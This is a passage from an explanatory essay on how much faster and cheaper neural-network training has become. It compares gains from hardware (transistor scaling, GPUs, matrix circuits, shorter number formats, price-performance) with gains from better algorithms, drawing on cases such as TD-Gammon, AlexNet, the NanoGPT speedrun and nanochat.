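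The final version did roughly 60,000 operations per second. At that speed, a PDP-11 with enough memory would have needed about 12 days for the 1989 digit run, compared with more than six months at the speed of the Fortran version. A training time calculated from a machine's speed alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more, depending on how efficient the program is.

### Was TD-Gammon possible in 1970?

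A commenter in a forum discussion of Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argued that if large computers of the 1960s could have trained the digit network in days, they might also have trained other well-known networks decades early. The examples were LeCun's digit networks, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, and TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. All had at most a few tens of thousands of weights, and the commenter thought they "seem within reach for the 1960s".

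The commenter estimated that training TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, and that $1 bought a million operations per second in 1970. Training on $10,000 of hardware would then take about a day.

The calculation is wrong even at that price, because $10,000 would buy 10 billion operations per second and training would take about half an hour. The price itself is the bigger problem. The CDC 7600, one of the fastest computers of 1970, sold for roughly $5 million and reached 3.3 million operations per second in Dongarra's comparison, or about $1.5 million for each million operations per second. Even at the machine's peak of 36.4 million, which the University of Edinburgh considers virtually impossible to sustain, the price would be nearly $140,000.

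At a price of $1.5 million, a budget of $10,000 would have bought less than 7,000 operations per second, and training TD-Gammon would have taken about a century. The 7090's memory cost about $1 per bit, according to computer-history.info, so $10,000 would have bought room for fewer than 300 weights. Memory had become cheaper by 1970, but the price would have had to fall about 70-fold for the budget to cover 20,000 weights.

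TD-Gammon needed about 310 times as much arithmetic as the digit network. A 7090 would have taken 13 years, a CDC 6600 about 16 months and a CDC 7600 about 70 days. With the price of the 7600 spread over five years of non-stop use, those 70 days would have cost about $190,000. A government laboratory could have paid for that, but training the backgammon program would have occupied one of the world's fastest computers for more than two months. The argument is much stronger for the digit network, which the same machine could have trained in an afternoon.

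The commenter also considered special hardware, such as a larger version of MINOS II, with magnetic cores that switch 10,000 times a second. With 10,000 weights all changing at that rate, a machine would do 100 million operations per second and train TD-Gammon in about two days, assuming that every weight had its own circuits and that these were never idle. But backpropagation makes circuits wait, because the corrections can't start until the network has produced its answer, and the error then has to travel back one layer at a time. Nobody had built a machine with the extra circuits needed to multiply the error by each weight.

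A computer engineer replied in the same discussion that such hardware would have been unavoidably expensive. Early computers saved money by using one small arithmetic unit over and over. This design suits a payroll program, which is short and reads each employee's record only once per pay period, but a neural network has to use every weight each time it produces an answer. The engineer also doubted there was much demand, because other programs could already read printed characters by detecting features such as lines and corners. An earlier digit network would therefore have saved the post office only a little money.

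Data was another obstacle for the digit network, although not for TD-Gammon, which produced its own data by playing. The tape could easily have held 7,291 pictures, but someone would first have had to collect, scan and label them. Without a scanner, they would have had to type the pictures onto about 29,000 punched cards, at one column per pixel.

The most serious obstacle was the lack of a training method. Liu argues in *Yuxi on the Wired* that neural networks stalled in the 1960s because researchers couldn't train larger ones, and that they recovered in the 1980s when backpropagation made this possible. In his account, researchers resisted the method for about twenty years, partly because they assumed that neurons either fire or don't. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the output. If a unit can only be on or off, a small change usually has no effect,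 so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Researchers also feared that training would get stuck at weights that no small change could improve, even though much better ones existed.

TD-Gammon also needed a second method, learning by comparing its estimate of who would win with its estimate a move later. Richard Sutton didn't publish the general form of this method until 1988. Someone with access to a CDC 7600 in 1970 would have had to invent both methods before starting the 70-day run.

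## How much faster and cheaper the hardware became

The CDC 7600, which would have needed 70 days to train TD-Gammon, had a peak speed of 36.4 million operations per second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip released in 2025, has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15, according to a hardware table from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is almost 70 million times faster, or one doubling every 2.1 years, and about twice the speed-up needed to cut a year to a second. The two peaks aren't strictly comparable, because the 7600 worked with 60-bit numbers and the newer chip's figure is for 16-bit numbers.

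### Smaller transistors and faster clocks

A processor does arithmetic with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year since the integrated circuit was invented. In 1975 he forecast a slower pace. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives that forecast as a doubling every 18 months, though people usually quote Moore's law as a doubling every two years.

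Smaller transistors also switch faster, so designers could raise the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes per second. They could do this without overheating the chip because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974:

**power per transistor ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate**

Capacitance measures how much charge it takes to switch a transistor. In Dennard scaling, the transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same proportion. If they shrink to 70%, capacitance also falls to about 70% and the square of the voltage to 49%, so each transistor uses only half as much power even with the clock running about 1.4 times faster. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before, although it does almost three times as much switching per second.

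Nordhaus's data give a rough idea of how much of the gain came from higher clock speeds. The median computer in his sample ran at 1 million cycles per second in the 1960s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, an 1,800-fold increase. Computing power rose about 290,000-fold, so the remaining factor of about 160 came from doing more work in each cycle. A 1960s machine might take many cycles to do one multiplication, whereas a later one could finish several at once.

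Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when switched off, so manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation. Without that reduction, doubling the number of transistors and raising the clock rate as before would double the heat. Clock rates have therefore stayed at a few billion cycles per second since then.

### Many operations at once

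Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) compares two kinds of benchmark score. A speed score is based on how long a computer takes to finish one task, and a rate score on how many tasks it completes in a given time. After 2005, speed scores improved more slowly, while rate scores kept their earlier pace until about 2015. The paper's figures imply that floating-point throughput per dollar rose about 430-fold between 2000 and 2022, while single-task speed per dollar rose only about 15-fold. Training benefits from the larger gain only when many of its calculations can run at the same time.

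Many of the calculations in training a neural network can be done at the same time, and GPUs do far more of them at once than ordinary processors do. An ordinary core has elaborate circuits for running one sequence of instructions quickly, while a GPU uses more of its area for simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers. This design suits computer graphics and neural networks.

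*A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) recounts two early tests. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network nearly 20 times faster on a GPU. In 2008, Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times over the best program for an ordinary processor.

Dan Cireşan, a researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described a similar gain to Communications of the ACM. Training a network to find dividing cells in microscope images took his group three days on a GPU, and he said it could have taken five months on an ordinary processor. That is a speed-up of about 50 times, although the five months is an estimate. This was a one-off gain from switching to another kind of chip, so it can't be extrapolated as an annual rate.

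### Matrix circuits and shorter numbers

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines one grid of numbers with another. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiply-and-add pairs but only 32 input numbers, because the calculation uses each number four times. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have had circuits that carry out a small matrix multiplication as a single instruction.

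Doing many multiply-and-adds with one matrix instruction saves a lot of overhead. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) gives energy figures for older chips. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its inputs uses about 30, twenty times as much. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic.

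Chip designers also shortened the numbers that the hardware multiplies. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit products, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16. Multiplication circuits shrink in a similar way when the numbers are shorter, so more of them fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Scientific programs often need 32 or 64 bits per number to limit rounding errors, but neural networks work well with less precision. According to Dean, 16 bits are generally enough for training. A trained network can often run on 8 or even 4 bits.

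Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, makes it possible to separate the two effects on a single chip. In Epoch AI's table, its peak is 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 3.1 × 10^13 with 16-bit numbers, and 1.2 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers in the matrix circuits. Halving the length of the numbers therefore about doubled the peak, and using the matrix circuits multiplied it by about another four.

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has also broken down the improvement over a longer period. The table compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU, with two later chips. The H100 figures come from an earlier presentation, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

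| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors and related improvements | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | not listed | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The Next Platform noted that smaller transistors and faster clocks account for a factor of only about 2.5 in the 1,000-fold gain in the H100 comparison. This probably understates the contribution of Moore's law, because smaller transistors made room for the matrix circuits. Any such division depends on which change gets the credit when two changes needed each other.

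These figures are also for running finished networks. Training generally can't skip the zeros, and until recently it rarely used numbers shorter than 16 bits. The peak speed that mattered for training rose about 560-fold in a little over 11 years, from 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the K20X, with 32-bit numbers, to 2.2 × 10^15 on the B200, with 16-bit numbers in matrix circuits. With 32-bit numbers and no matrix circuits, the B200 would be only 16 times as fast as the K20X, even though it is made of two of the largest pieces of silicon Nvidia's manufacturer can produce. The matrix circuits and shorter numbers account for the remaining factor of 35.

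Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed without matrix circuits rose 36% a year across AI chips, doubling every 2.3 years. Another Epoch AI article put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, so this part of the trend is fairly uncertain.

Number formats will make future comparisons of hardware speed harder. NVIDIA lists a planned site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 160 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 16-bit training and 1,400 × 10^18 for 4-bit training. The 4-bit speed is almost nine times higher, but a training run gets that gain only if its calculations work with 4-bit numbers.

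### Speed per dollar

A faster chip lowers the hardware cost of training only if its performance has risen by more than its price. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, according to Epoch AI, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

In earlier decades, computing power per dollar rose faster than speed because computers were also getting cheaper. From the 1960s to 2000–2006, the cost of a given amount of computing in Nordhaus's sample fell by a factor of about 250 million, roughly 860 times the factor by which the median machine's speed rose.

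To compare machines across such a long period, Nordhaus measured them against a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For later machines he used standard tests, and he spread each machine's purchase price over its working life. The table combines his series with newer ones. He and Coyle and Hampton all reported logarithmic rates, which the table converts into ordinary annual growth. For example, Coyle and Hampton's figure of about 8% a year for GPUs after 2015 becomes 21%.

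| Period | Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | computers | 57% a year | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | computers | 53% | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | computers | 44% | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | computers | 24% | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | computers | 110% | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | computers | 84% | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
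| 2000–2005 | ordinary processors | 57% | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | ordinary processors | 23% | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | ordinary processors | 3% | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 39% | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The pace of improvement has varied a lot. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slow growth around the 1970s. The 21-year doubling time for ordinary processors averages four scores. One of them, floating-point speed on a single task, became more expensive after 2015. The doubling time for floating-point throughput was about seven years.

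The newest series, from Epoch AI, measures price-performance slightly differently. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in its numbers, so halving the bits to double the speed doesn't count as progress. It then averages over the chips that customers bought in each quarter. On this measure, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With only 12 quarters of data, the likely range for average growth is 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

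Prices also depend on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays to have it made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit.

Price-performance can rise much faster than training time falls. The rates for computers and ordinary processors imply that price-performance rose more than 500,000-fold between 1989 and 2022, yet the digit network trained only about 2,900 times faster. Much of the gap probably arises because a laptop costs far less than an engineering workstation did, and because such a small network used only a fraction of the laptop's computing power.

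### Speed per watt

Electricity is part of the cost of training, and the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to about 2000 and every 2.6 years after that, according to Koomey (2017), *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*. He attributes the slowdown to the end of reductions in chip voltage.

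The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years, and lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of three years for GPUs used in AI.

Speed per watt has grown more slowly than speed per chip because the chips use more power. In Dally's comparison, the B200 is about 5,000 times faster than the K20X but only 1,250 times more efficient, so it must draw about four times as much power. NVIDIA's planned Rubin site would use 100 megawatts and perform 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit training. That is only slightly higher than the H100's figure, but the H100's figure counts only the chip's power, whereas a whole site also has to power cooling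 and other equipment.

### The cost of 10^26 operations in 1946, 2012 and 2026

An MIT FutureTech essay illustrates these trends by estimating what it would have cost to train a model like Claude Opus on hardware from three different years. Its appendix gives enough information to repeat the calculation.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in FLOP/s | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 |
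| Assumed utilisation | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Purchase or rental price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 an hour |
| Electricity | 150 kW at $0.02 per kWh | 8,200 kW at $0.06 per kWh | included in the rent |
| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | not needed |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 dollars | $8.6 × 10^21 | $12 billion | $105 million |

ENIAC would have done 1.4 × 10^11 operations if it had run without a break for nine years. Building it and powering it for that long would have cost about $724,000, or roughly $5 per million operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would have cost $5.1 × 10^20 in dollars of the time, or about 17 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

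Titan would have done about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in seven years, so the job would have taken 67 such machines seven years. At $127 million each, including electricity, they would have cost $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. The same job takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s.

The cost therefore fell about 719 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012 and 114-fold between 2012 and 2026. The essay gives the first figure as 719 trillion, which is a thousand times higher than its own dollar amounts imply.

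Computing per dollar has improved only slightly more slowly since 2012 than before, although the essay describes the efficiency gains since then as minimal. It doubled every 1.7 years in the first period and about every two years in the second. Even the corrected figures make the slowdown look larger than it was, because the first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14.

The more recent figure also depends on the assumed rent. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying almost twice the essay's $1.50 in October 2026. At $2.74 an hour, the training run would cost about $192 million, and the fall since 2012 would be 62-fold, with a doubling time of 2.3 years. But the H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more per dollar. Some of the saving since 2012 came from less precise arithmetic, because Titan's peak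 is for 64-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones.

### Why chips rarely reach their peak speed

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached its circuits, and the speed of moving data has improved much more slowly than the speed of arithmetic. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found that the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while the rate at which main memory could deliver data rose 100-fold and the rate at which chips could exchange data rose 30-fold. Each number that arrives from memory must therefore be used in about 600 times as many operations as before to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

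The B200's memory delivers 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the chip must do 275 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak of 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so it must be used in 550 operations, or 275 multiply-and-add pairs, each time it is loaded. A layer that uses each weight once per example would therefore need a batch of about 275 examples. With one example at a time, the chip would reach at most 0.4% of its peak because it would spend most of its time waiting for weights.

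Nvidia's Rubin chips only partly address this. They are 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit training, but their memory is 2.8 times as fast and the links between chips only about twice as fast, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that reading from main memory takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory, and concludes that future gains will depend more on moving less data than on adding arithmetic circuits.

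A small network can fit in a chip's own memory, but it may need too little arithmetic to keep all the chip's arithmetic units busy. One training step of the 1989 digit network takes about 380,000 operations. At its peak rate, a B200 would finish them in 0.17 nanoseconds, less than one clock cycle, which is impossible because the layers have to run one after another. Karpathy found that an A100 trained this network more slowly than his laptop, so the GPU must have been running at less than 0.004% of its 32-bit peak.

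The gap between peak and delivered speed is older than GPUs. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, describes ANNA, a chip his group at Bell Labs built around 1990 to run trained digit-reading networks. At its peak, it could process 4 billion connections per second. In practice, it took about a millisecond to run a network with 130,000 connections, about 3% of its peak rate. This was still about 500 times faster than the best workstations, but reprogrammable chips caught up within two years. LeCun concluded that whole-system performance matters much more than raw speed.

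### Was hardware the main thing holding AI back?

MIT FutureTech's essay considers four inputs to AI: ideas, training data, efficient hardware and money. It uses its cost comparison to argue that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint for most of the past 70 years, meaning that more of the other three wouldn't have helped much.

The essay argues that many of the ideas came early. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of a text from statistics, and Rosenblatt was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. Researchers also discovered early versions of backpropagation several times before it was widely used. The essay suggests that researchers with faster machines would have seen sooner which ideas worked. The data depended on hardware too, since a huge collection of online text requires millions of people with cheap computers. Money could not have solved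 the problem either, because training Claude Opus on ENIACs would have cost about 70 million times current world economic output.

Dean's experience supports this. As a student in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training a neural network with 64 processors, hoping the added computing power would be enough for more interesting problems. He later concluded that the field had needed about a million times more computing power, which became available around 2008. His estimate roughly fits the price series. Nordhaus's rates imply a roughly 33,000-fold gain between 1990 and 2006, and the early GPU experiments added another factor of 20 to 70.

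Nobody could have afforded to train Claude Opus in 1946, but it is an extreme example, and hardware may not have been what prevented smaller, useful networks. In 1964, a CDC 6600 could have trained the 1989 digit network in a couple of days, if anyone had known how.

According to LeCun, multiplication was so slow in the early decades that researchers used units that were either on or off, which need only addition when their inputs are also on or off. He argues that the smoothly varying units needed for backpropagation became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add pairs per second. The CDC 7600 had already passed that speed in 1969, but it cost about $5 million. In the late 1980s a researcher could have a machine approaching that speed in an office and use it for days at a time. This suggests that price-performance mattered more for new ideas than the speed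 of the fastest computer. MIT FutureTech makes a similar argument.

Slow computers are only one of the reasons LeCun gives for neural networks losing popularity in the mid-1990s. He also says that few applications had enough labelled data, that neural-network software took a lot of work to write, and that many institutions didn't share theirs.

The essay also says that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012, but with the right cost ratio the figure is about 1.7. Its growth rates for investment, 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since, look more like rates for training compute. At 4.3-fold a year, even $1 of spending in 2012 would have grown to about $740 million by 2026.

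If they are rates for training compute, the argument becomes stronger. Training compute grew about 420 billion-fold up to 2012, and cheaper hardware could account for all of that growth. Since 2012, training compute has grown about 740 million-fold, and cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only 114.

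## How much of the fall came from better methods

Better methods reduce the arithmetic a task needs, and this reduction multiplies with the speedup from faster hardware. To measure it, researchers choose a task and a target score, then find the least training compute needed to reach that score with each year's methods. The score has to stay fixed because developers usually use better methods to get better results rather than to reduce compute.

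### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares later networks with AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained the later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that score. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in a pass and the number of passes.

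By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same result. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same seven years, so better methods and better hardware together would have cut the cost of that result about 480-fold.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
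|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but learned in an eleventh of the passes through the training data. ShuffleNet saved more on arithmetic, because it left out many of the connections between units. EfficientNet, which came partly from an automated search for good designs, matched AlexNet after four passes.

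Hernandez and Brown also credited batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a convenient range, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They tested few of these changes separately, so they relied partly on what the original developers said about their own networks.

The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those 62 would reduce the gain to 30-fold. The learning rate schedule also affected the result. The original schedules cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks matched AlexNet on pass 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four.

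Other choices made the estimate too low. It leaves out savings from storing numbers in fewer bits and from better use of GPUs. It also starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the methods that made AlexNet possible.

Progress was about as fast at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, where the compute needed halved every 17 months. It was faster in translation, where the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives a faster pace for image recognition, with improvements in algorithms equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. That estimate comes from a statistical model of about a hundred networks rather than from retraining networks.

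### About threefold a year for language models

AlexNet's accuracy is now a historical target, and most recent estimates are for language models. The best known comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the score. They started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to large training runs:

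**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each weight and each piece of text more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate, and chose the rates that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the rates for weights and text together give the rate for compute.

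The required compute halved about every eight months, which is a reduction of nearly threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

The uncertainty is very large. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, then widened it to 2 to 22 months in the published version, even though that was only a 90% interval. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by the study's first author, Anson Ho, gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold improvement a year, based on updated data.

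One reason is that newer models have also been larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Another is that the statistical model assumes every laboratory's methods are equally good at a given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, perhaps by as much as a factor of nine, and Ho accepted that the criticism might be devastating.

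A simpler approach is to compare the training compute of successive models that reach the same level of capability, but this can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

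Most of the estimates Epoch AI lists are between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His guess covers more than the 2024 study does, because it includes the further training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model.

### Image records, from hours to seconds

Speed records avoid some of these statistical problems because competitors report the time a run actually took. But those times reflect the combined effects of better methods, new chips and more chips.

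The time to train an ImageNet network on rented cloud machines fell from about three hours in late 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019, roughly a 120-fold speed-up. Nvidia's results from the same period suggest that most of such a gain came from using more chips. In 2017, a machine with eight V100 chips took eight hours to train ResNet-50. In July 2019, 1,536 of the same chips took 80 seconds. The run was 360 times faster with 192 times as many chips, so better software and connections accounted for only a factor of about 1.9.

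The 80-second run was an entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies train specified networks to a fixed accuracy. A year later, Google trained ResNet-50 in under 30 seconds with 4,096 of its own TPU v3 chips. MLPerf has since added much larger language models. In November 2025, Nvidia reported completing the Llama 3.1 405B test in ten minutes with more than 5,000 Blackwell chips. That test covers only a small part of the model's full training.

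Better methods contributed much more on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. People compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it as quickly as possible. In 2018, the research group fast.ai needed 341 seconds on one V100. David Page, a researcher at the company Myrtle, cut this to 26 seconds on the same type of chip in 2019. By late 2024, Keller Jordan, an independent researcher at the time, had reached 2.6 seconds on one A100.

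Training time fell from 341 seconds to 2.6, a 130-fold speed-up with no increase in the number of chips. The A100's peak 16-bit speed is 2.5 times the V100's, so fewer operations and higher utilisation must account for a factor of at least 50. The job was also small, since even at peak speed an A100 can do less than 10^15 FLOP in 2.6 seconds.

### The GPT-2 speedrun

Jordan also started the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people race to train a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Every entry uses the same text collection, target loss and hardware (eight H100 chips), so any speed-up comes from the program. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

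The first 15-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun record took about eight months, while the next halving took more than a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record reached three minutes by January 2025 and stayed close to that until July. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) puts record 78 at 85.56 seconds and refers to records up to number 82.

Much of the early gain came from catching up with published research. METR attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors imported directly, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and 1.6 to new inventions. The most influential invention was Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, which developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Contributors set some other records with little more than a newer version of a software library.

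METR estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour. At that rate, halving the training time again would take around 1,100 hours. AI agents have also set records, and in METR's own tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were due to random variation in training time between runs.

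Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, estimated that everything else, including higher utilisation, contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The starting program already used the chips well, so there was little room for improvement. Gundlach warned that some of the tricks work only at this size of model.

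### One speed-up split into its parts

The full-size GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, is a better case for separating methods from hardware because everything changed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI trained the model in 168 hours for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model in 3.04 hours, for about $73, that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests.

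Karpathy describes the original hardware as 32 TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each. The table counts 128 chips because $8 an hour was the price of a four-chip device, which Gundlach lists at 420 trillion operations per second. The table also uses Karpathy's estimate, reported by Gundlach, that GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The 6 × N × D rule then gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP for GPT-2. Nanochat's log gives 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for its own training run.

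| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in FLOP | 9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21× faster |
| Peak speed per chip in FLOP/s | 1.05 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 9.4× faster |
| Number of chips | 128 | 8 | 16× slower |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5× faster |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55× faster |

The new machine's total peak speed is about 60% of the old one's, because it has fewer chips. The 55-fold speed-up therefore came entirely from less arithmetic and higher utilisation, which together contributed a factor of about 94.

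The split between those two is uncertain, because OpenAI didn't publish how much text the model had processed. If the model processed 300 billion tokens, the compute saving would be 62-fold and the utilisation gain only 1.5-fold. Their product would stay at 94, since it depends only on the times and the peak speeds.

Storing numbers in fewer bits and using larger batches cut nanochat's training time further, to 2.76 hours in early February, and switching to a different text dataset cut it to 2.02 hours in March. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a later run of 1.65 hours, about 100 times faster than the original.

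### New software on old machines

Another way to compare the effects of methods and hardware is to run the methods of one period on the hardware of another. Hippke (2020) did this for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke looked at how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

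He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, older programs and versions of Stockfish that could examine fewer positions per game. He then used old benchmarks to convert the number of positions into computer speed. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 chip could do about 70 million.

With the right program, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that the new software's advantage, at its greatest, was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. But he calculated the speed of the 486 instead of running the program on one, and he warned that very old machines might not have enough memory.

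The advantage of new programs over old ones was also smaller on the slower computers of the 386 era, before the 486. Hippke thought this was because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared progress in software and hardware using SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, as Ho and colleagues recount. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so about twenty years of better software had helped roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware.

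Neither experiment involved training a neural network. The results also vary widely between problems. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms in which 30–43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others barely improved.

### Gains that grow with the size of the job

Sorting a list is a simple example of how the gain from a better method can depend on the size of the problem. A basic method makes about n² comparisons to sort n items, while a good one makes about n × log₂ n. The good method needs about 100 times fewer comparisons for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million. The measured gain is 500 times larger for the longer list, even though the methods are the same.

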